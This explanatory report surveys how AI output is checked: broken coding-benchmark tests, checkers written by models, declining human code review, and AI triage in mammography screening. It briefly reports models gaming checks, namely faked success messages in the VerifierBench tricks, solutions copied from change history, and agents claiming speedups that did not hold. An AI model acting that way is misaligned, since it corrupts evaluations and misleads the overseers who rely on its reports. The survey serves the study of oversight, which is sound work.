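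Suppose the programmer asks for a function that lists the divisors of a number. The test for 12 compares the result with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12. A model writes a function that finds divisors in pairs and returns 1, 12, 2, 6, 3, 4. The programmer didn't specify an order, so the answer is correct and the failed test is a false rejection.

Both errors come from the specification. The test suite checks a short list of inputs and outputs, which omits most of what the programmer wanted and may add details that were not in the request.

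A test suite also rarely returns "unknown", even when it has checked nothing. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened the tests of several existing benchmarks and discarded 35 of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench because the program that read the results counted skipped tests as passes. The test for another Terminal-Bench task opened a web page in a browser and passed if no alert appeared, so it also passed when the browser failed to start. In one SWE-bench case, a change that did nothing could get full credit because the grader had found no tests to count. In each case, the result should have been "unknown", but the pipeline recorded a pass, so no reviewer had a reason to look.

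### What engineers found in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench (2023) consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the code as it was before a human fixed the problem, along with a description of the problem, and writes a change. The grader then runs tests that were hidden from the model. Some failed before the human fix and passed after it, and these check whether the model's change solves the problem. Others passed both before and after, and these check whether the change broke anything else.

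According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers had already tried to remove the faulty problems in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as "SWE-bench Verified". For the new audit, OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

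They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In one, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original fix added a helper function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name, although the description doesn't mention it. A working solution that gives its helper a different name fails at the import, before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one of these, the task was to add a missing root, x = 0, to the output of a function that solves xⁿ = a modulo p. The original change also fixed two other problems, and the tests covered all three, so a model that did exactly what was described failed. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

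The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. OpenAI chose problems that o3, a strong model, kept failing, and tests that reject correct work are most common among those. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. That is still above the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The selection also makes the audit a poor measure of false acceptances, because o3 probably passed problems with weak tests every time, which kept them out of the sample.

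Overly strict tests can also reward a model for what it remembers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes for Django, the project the task came from. A model that relied only on the description would probably have failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

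It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis.

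| | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

From these figures, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure should be lower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks that are broken but easy to pass because their tests are weak.

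Most of the faults again cause false rejections. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specified one space and the hidden test required two. But engineers also chose weak tests, which let incomplete work through, as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher. This was the largest difference between the two reviews.

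The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. The engineers counted only 482 tasks without a serious fault, so the models must have passed at least 105 faulty ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses may explain others. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had also caught some models copying the solution from a project's change history.

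### Checkers that models write themselves

Many of these tests were too strict because their authors wrote them to confirm one particular fix. A model could instead write a checker from the task description alone. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to do this for 222 tasks, which involved calling software tools, changing records in simulated systems such as a bank's, and repairing code. Each model received the same information a solver would get and had to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects all others.

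The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid. The valid ones included alternatives to the reference solution. The invalid ones included 798 attempts to trick the checker, for example by faking a success message.

| Model that wrote the checkers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Tricks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
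| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid solutions rejected, minus 100. If the checker always returns a verdict, this equals Youden's index J in percent. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 62.1, or a J of 0.62.

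A J of 0.62 would be good enough for training if the errors were scattered across tasks, but they weren't. Among the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. Such a checker has a J of 0, and a model trained with it would learn nothing from the task. In a separate set of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote 68 to 75 such checkers for the 222 tasks.

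One of them was for a banking task, in which a customer-service program had to submit a card application and record why the customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra gave its checker a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the checker rejected them all. The model had tried the checker on its own solution, but the trial failed because the model had used up its allowed test runs. It noted in its final message that the check was incomplete, but the checker's verdicts didn't include that warning, so the checker reported nine rejections instead of an unknown result.

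Running each checker on one solution known to be correct would expose every checker that rejects everything. Someone has to supply that solution, and one isn't enough to catch narrower mistakes. For a task in the Django project, GPT-6 Astra tested its checker with a valid fix in one file, which passed, but the checker rejected valid fixes in some other files. Yin and colleagues suggest varying whatever the task leaves open, such as the file or the format, to see whether the verdict changes. They haven't measured how much this would help.

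### Passing the tests and passing a maintainer

The *maintainers* of an open-source project decide which changes to *merge*, or add to the shared code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with test results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. It did not tell them which changes were AI-written.

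The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although all of them were already in the code. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Not all of these are false acceptances. Some changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests don't cover. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

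The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit, because METR's sample didn't consist of the hardest problems, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, about the share of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's engineers found faulty.

A maintainer's approval can also be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged changes that AI agents claimed would make a program faster. Nine of them brought no significant gain or slowed the program down on its main workload. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Most of the merged fixes came with tests that also pass on the old code, so passing them doesn't show that the fix achieved anything.

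*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) proposes a way to find false acceptances without rereading everything. Its tool, PatchDiff, searches for inputs on which an AI's fix and the original fix behave differently, and a person decides whether the difference is an error. For the leap-year function, comparison with a correct version could turn up the year 2100, and the reviewer could see within seconds which version was right. New work has no original fix to compare with. A team could compare fixes from two different models, but would miss any mistake that both models made.

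### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how large-scale AI adoption affected code review at a mid-sized software company. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests* (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use.

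Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in January–April 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI probably didn't cause all of this growth. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

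Over the study, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. About half received a *silent approval*, in which a person approves the change without comment.

The table combines these shares with the growth in output, starting from 100 changes. It is calculated from the published figures and doesn't appear in the paper. The paper doesn't give the month in which the human-review share was 89%, so the calculation assumes that the early shares applied to the first months of 2025.

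| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 44 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 98 |
| No human review | 11 | 67 |
| All changes | 100 | 209 |

People reviewed 142 changes instead of 89, an increase of 60%, but 48 of the 53 additional reviews were silent approvals. Over the same period, the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose sixfold, from 11 to 67.

Automated review covered about 176 of the 209 changes, leaving about 33 without it. No person reviewed 67 of the changes, so at least half of those 67 had an automated review. The rest may have had no review at all.

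These figures are for a constant number of developers. The company's total output grew 3.1 times, so about nine times as many changes went without human review in April 2026 as before.

### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

If 12 changes arrive each day and reviewers can handle 10, the backlog grows by two a day. After 100 working days it holds 200 changes, and a new one waits 20 working days for its turn.

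Delays become serious well before that point. Let λ be the average number of arrivals per day and μ the number that reviewers can handle. In the simplest model of a queue, where both arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from submission to a finished review is

1 / (μ − λ) days.

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day, the wait for a review is 0.2 days when 5 changes arrive per day, 1 day when 9 arrive and 10 days when 9.9 arrive. A team that almost doubles its output, from 5 changes a day to 9.9, therefore waits 50 times as long for a review, even though its reviewers work as fast as before.

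A company can avoid this by finding more reviewers, spending less time on each review, or reviewing a smaller share of the changes. The time available has to cover the time needed:

changes × share reviewed × time per review = reviewers × time each reviewer spends.

At the company in the study, the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so people had 2.37 times as many changes to review. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. If each reviewer spent as many hours on reviews as before, the average review could take only 63% as long (1.5 / 2.37). If people had still reviewed 89% of the changes, the average review could have taken only 48% as long. He and colleagues didn't measure how long reviews took, but their counts are consistent with shorter reviews. The median reviewer wrote comments on about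 three changes a month throughout, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled.

As output grew in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes also took longer, with the time from first commit to merge peaking at at least about 66 hours. The delay then shrank because fewer changes received a written human comment, which is a slower kind of review, rather than because reviewers had become faster. For changes that did receive one, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth.

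The company was unusually keen on AI, but other projects show signs of the same pressure. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection from GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged changes by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. Many open-source projects have only one or two regular contributors, so there may have been nobody else to review the changes.

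Larger organisations offer a better comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI and finds that human review generally declined as signs of AI-written code increased. AI-assisted changes had a lower review rate than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the study weights the results by contributor. This may be because a few prolific contributors use AI heavily and get little review for anything they submit.

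### Two readings of a flat revert rate

A *revert* undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. If less human review had let many more bugs through, reverts should have become more common. At the company in the study, they instead fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because the review that decides what to merge had also changed.

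Automated review may be good enough, and He and colleagues offer some further support for this hopeful reading. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been more active in general rather than occupied with repairs. The company may also have lost little by dropping some human reviews, if reviewers would have approved many of those changes without comment after a quick glance.

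Review programs can find real bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, asked AI agents to review 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug within its first five comments in 79.6% of the cases where a human reviewer had caught it before the merge. It did so in 64.2% of the cases where people found the bug only after the merge, a more encouraging result because the original review had missed those bugs.

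The agents still missed more than a third of the escaped bugs, and they did worse on 800 tasks from a large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needs to know the rest of the project. Yang and colleagues could only include bugs that somebody eventually found. Agents have improved quickly. The agent caught 47.7% of the open-source bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and 71.9% with Opus 5 five months later. The company that He and colleagues studied probably relied on weaker programs during most of its growth.

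On a less hopeful reading, reverts miss the defects that matter. The share of AI-written changes at the company rose most steeply after November 2025, so most AI-written changes were less than six months old in April 2026. A security hole or a design that makes later work harder can take longer than that to cause visible trouble. Developers may also fix a defect they notice instead of reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug reports, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

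Fast growth also lowers the measured revert rate, because reverts of older changes are divided by a larger number of new ones. Suppose developers undo 2% of all changes, always two months later. If the company made 100 changes in January and 130 in March, March has two reverts and 130 changes, a rate of 1.5%. The revert rate appears to have fallen by almost a quarter, although the code is no better.

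The flat rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It is weak evidence that automated review can replace human review, because the rate would also have stayed flat if defects were slow to appear. Engineers at the company could test this by reviewing a random sample of merged changes that no person had read. If they reviewed 300 and found no serious defects, that would put the rate of serious defects below about 1%, and 300 is a small number for a company that averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. Comparing this sample with a sample of changes that people had approved would show how many defects human review had been preventing, provided that the two groups contained similar kinds of work.

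## Breast-cancer screening: an automated sorter with measured human review

Breast-screening programmes eventually learn about most of the cancers they miss, because an overlooked tumour usually grows until the woman or her doctor notices it. The company that doubled its code output could only guess how many bugs its reviewers had missed. The screening software sorts X-ray images of the breast (mammograms) rather than checking another AI system's output, but it does decide which cases get more human attention. Researchers have measured its effect on patients and on the people who read the images, in studies of more than half a million women.

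In screening, a "positive" result means suspected cancer, so a false positive is an unnecessary recall and corresponds to a verifier's false rejection. A missed cancer corresponds to a false acceptance.

### Two readers, and three ways to need them less often

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. They can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. At 50 readings an hour, each extra cancer takes about 45 hours of a radiologist's time. Double reading still misses many cancers. Germany's programme detected only about 70% of them between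 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so researchers have tried to use the second reading, or both readings, more selectively. One design uses a risk score to decide whether one or two people read a scan. Another uses software to classify the cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to a radiologist. A third trains a separate model to predict, for each case, whether the software or the clinicians are more likely to be right.

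### The Swedish trial

The risk-score design has the best evidence, which comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. A commercial program, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. After a first look at scans scored 8 or higher, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas.

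The software failed to score 368 scans, and these went to standard double reading. A missing score therefore led to more human review, unlike in the coding benchmarks that counted skipped tests as passes.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the interval cancers from the final follow-up. *Interval cancers* are cancers diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of the last one.

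| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Readings fell by 44.2%, almost entirely because about 49,000 scans no longer had a second reader. The researchers didn't measure the time saved, but at 50 readings an hour it would be about 970 hours.

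The AI group also had 29% more cancers found at screening (95% range 9% to 51%) and almost the same number of false positives. This doesn't show that sorting alone improves detection, because the radiologists also had the scores, the marks and an instruction to recall the riskiest 1% of cases unless the finding was obviously false. Other live studies changed different parts of the process. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 4% gain from replacing one of two radiologists with AI, and a 13.8% gain in a Korean study that gave AI support to single readers. It advises against averaging the three results because the studies addressed different questions.

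### Whether the extra cancers mattered

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test because they include the tumours that readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

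The trial hasn't shown a reduction in interval cancers, because the range is also compatible with 18% more of them, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial was designed to show that AI support causes at most 20% more interval cancers. It narrowly did, which is a strong result for a method that removed nearly half of the readings.

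Gommers and colleagues also report that *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose from 73.8% (262 of 355 cancers in the table) to 80.5% (338 of 420). Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, but the AI group has 65 more. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from any due to chance, the extra tumours must be ones that would otherwise have been found after the two years, or never. If many would never have been found, the rise in sensitivity overstates the benefit.

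The types of tumour found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the slowest-growing kind of non-invasive tumour was no more common than in the control group. But there were more invasive tumours of the lowest grade, 100 compared with 67. The next screening rounds should show whether early detection reduces the number of advanced cancers.

### What reading the low-risk scans achieves

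Lång and colleagues published results by risk score for the first 80,000 women in the trial, about half of whom had AI support.

| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software sorted well. The 7% of scans that two people read contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Of the 490 highest-scoring scans, more than one in four showed cancer.

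If nobody had read the scans with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists would have saved another 30,464 readings, two thirds of those that remained, and missed up to six cancers. That is about 100 hours of reading saved per missed cancer, roughly twice the time programmes already spend on each extra cancer that a second reader finds. Under Chow's rule, the choice would fall to whoever sets the value of finding a cancer early. Some of the six may also have been found because the women reported a lump, and a program that looks only at images doesn't have that information.

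The six don't include cancers that both the software and the single reader missed. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* gives an idea of these from a different screening method, which images the breast in layers. Of 46 interval cancers, 19 had AI scores of 1 to 7. When radiologists looked at those 19 again, knowing that cancer had followed, they still saw nothing suspicious in 12, so more readers would not have helped with these. The other seven showed at least a slight sign, but radiologists would have had no chance to notice it if a program had automatically cleared low-risk scans.

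### Letting the software decide the confident cases

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a design with two thresholds. The software clears scans that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A radiologist decides the rest, just as a human reviewer decides the cases on which a language-model judge abstains.

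The researchers applied this to old German scans, using the radiologists' original decisions. The table shows results from two clinics whose scans the developers hadn't used to build the software. *Specificity* is the share of healthy women that the reader or system correctly clears.

| | Cleared by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
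| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Referral, more cases cleared | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Referral, fewer cases cleared | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall but better on cases where its confidence was high, so the two together did better than either alone. The confidence thresholds determine how much of the gain comes as more cancers found, fewer recalls or less work.

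These results have two weaknesses. The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so tumours that both radiologists had missed were left out of the sensitivity figures. Leaving them out makes a large difference. In British data with 39 months of follow-up, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a first-reader sensitivity of 43.7%, about half the German figure. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident verdict and read the referred scans as they had in an ordinary list.

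A later version of the same software has since been used daily at 12 German screening sites. In the PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Radiologists still read every scan. The software tagged about 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, it displayed a warning and prompted a second look.

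In the AI group of 260,739 women, readers saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have flagged some of them. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

In PRAIM, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6%, with slightly fewer recalls. But PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some read the scans tagged "normal" there before switching to other software for the rest, which put more of the suspicious scans in the control group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported difference comes from a statistical correction. The correction is reasonable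 and held up in several checks, but MASAI's comparison doesn't need one. Of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, about 0.6 were non-invasive, a larger share than in MASAI.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" scans. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. The saving in time would have been smaller because radiologists already read these scans faster, in 39 seconds on average, against 67 for the others. At those speeds, the "normal" scans took up about 46% of reading time in the AI group.

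### Learning whom to trust

A case that is hard for the software may be just as hard for a radiologist, so referring it may gain little. CoDoC, a system from Google's AI researchers, therefore compares the software with clinicians on past cases for which the software's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis are all known. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*.

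Suppose that for past scans with scores between 0.3 and 0.4, the software was right 90% of the time and the clinicians 94%. CoDoC would send new scans in this range to the clinicians. If the software was right 99.5% of the time for scores below 0.1 and the clinicians 98%, CoDoC would use the software's verdict for new scans in that range. These numbers are invented, and a real system would also weigh missed cancers more heavily than false alarms. CoDoC needs only the scores and the past decisions, not the images, so a hospital could add it to software it already has.

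On old scans from the British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while missing the same share of cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The test was retrospective, so these results also depend on the assumption that clinicians would decide referred cases as they had before. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising severe scarring and the software at early scarring, and the combined system needed a radiologist for only 8% to 26% of cases.

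A rule learned from past scores works only if a given score means the same thing on new scans. When Google ran its mammography system on live cases at 12 British sites, without influencing care, the threshold had to be reset because the data's distribution had shifted. A similar shift occurred in MASAI. Transpara's developers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of scans a score of 10, but only 7.2% got one. This led to fewer second readings in that trial, but such a shift could lead to more missed cancers in a design that clears scans without a reader.

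### How sorting changes the reader's task

Sorting gives radiologists a different mix of scans from the one on which they developed their accuracy. For a radiologist with the German average of 87.2% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, about 7% of flagged scans show cancer in an ordinary list with 6 cancers per 1,000 scans. In a list with 72 per 1,000, as among MASAI's double-read scans, about 51% of flagged scans would show cancer with the same sensitivity and specificity.

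Real results differed similarly. In the first MASAI analysis, half of the women radiologists recalled from the high-risk group had cancer, compared with 8% in the group with one reader. But the calculation assumes specificity stays the same, and healthy scans with high scores are probably harder to clear than ordinary ones. At a specificity of 80%, only a quarter of the flagged scans would show cancer. Programmes therefore have to measure how well people judge referred cases using those cases.

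A radiologist who reads only scans with scores of 1 to 7 sees one detectable cancer in about 100 hours of work. It's hard to stay alert for something that rare, especially when the software has already rated the scan low-risk.

Seeing the software's output can also sway readers towards its errors, an effect called *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

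| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half of the time. A wrong BI-RADS rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Still, if reviewers correct only a fifth of the software's mistakes, a pipeline that treats them as an independent check will have far more errors than its designers expect.

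The MASAI radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms, so they weren't simply following the software. Lång and colleagues had hoped the scores would bias readers usefully, with low scores making them less likely to recall healthy women and high scores making them look harder. Low scores could also have led readers to overlook tumours, but the interval cancers give no sign that this happened on a large scale. However, the readers were experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read scans alone. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the software could grow over time.

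PRAIM offers a hint that tagging scans as normal may have made readers less careful. Among scans the software tagged this way, doctors found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group. Readers who saw the tag also read these scans quickly, half of them in 16 seconds or less. But the evidence is too thin to settle the matter, because the rates rest on only 20 and 25 cancers, the readers chose which scans to read with AI, and they recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" scans in the AI group than in the control group.

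Designers can choose what the reader sees and when. In PRAIM, the warning appeared only after the radiologist had cleared the scan, so it couldn't influence the first judgment. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) tested referral messages on wildlife images from conservation work. People became more accurate when the system told them it had deferred the case but didn't reveal its prediction. Knowing that a case is hard may prompt people to look more closely, whereas an unreliable prediction gives them something to copy. The participants weren't radiologists, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic.

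### What screening has that most checks of AI output lack

MASAI could measure missed cases because Sweden has a cancer registry, tissue samples give a nearly certain diagnosis, and every participant had at least two years of follow-up. Even then, the trial needed about 100,000 women to show that the new method was at most 20% worse, because interval cancers are rare. A company that checks chatbot answers or code usually has no such registry, and a customer who gets a wrong answer may never find out.

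Screening programmes also know roughly how many scans to expect, since they invite women at fixed intervals, whereas the supply of AI-written code can double within a year. Most of the MASAI radiologists read more than 5,000 scans annually and could learn from the results of the women they recalled. Few people who review AI output get as much practice or such clear feedback. Tumours also don't adapt to the screening software, while a model in training can learn to get errors past its verifier.

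Software updates are a difficulty in both settings. MASAI tested a single version of Transpara, while the software in PRAIM went through ten updates during the study, three of which changed the underlying AI models. Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms with their outcomes so that researchers can test new versions without waiting another two years. Researchers could then measure how well a new version scores the old scans, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.
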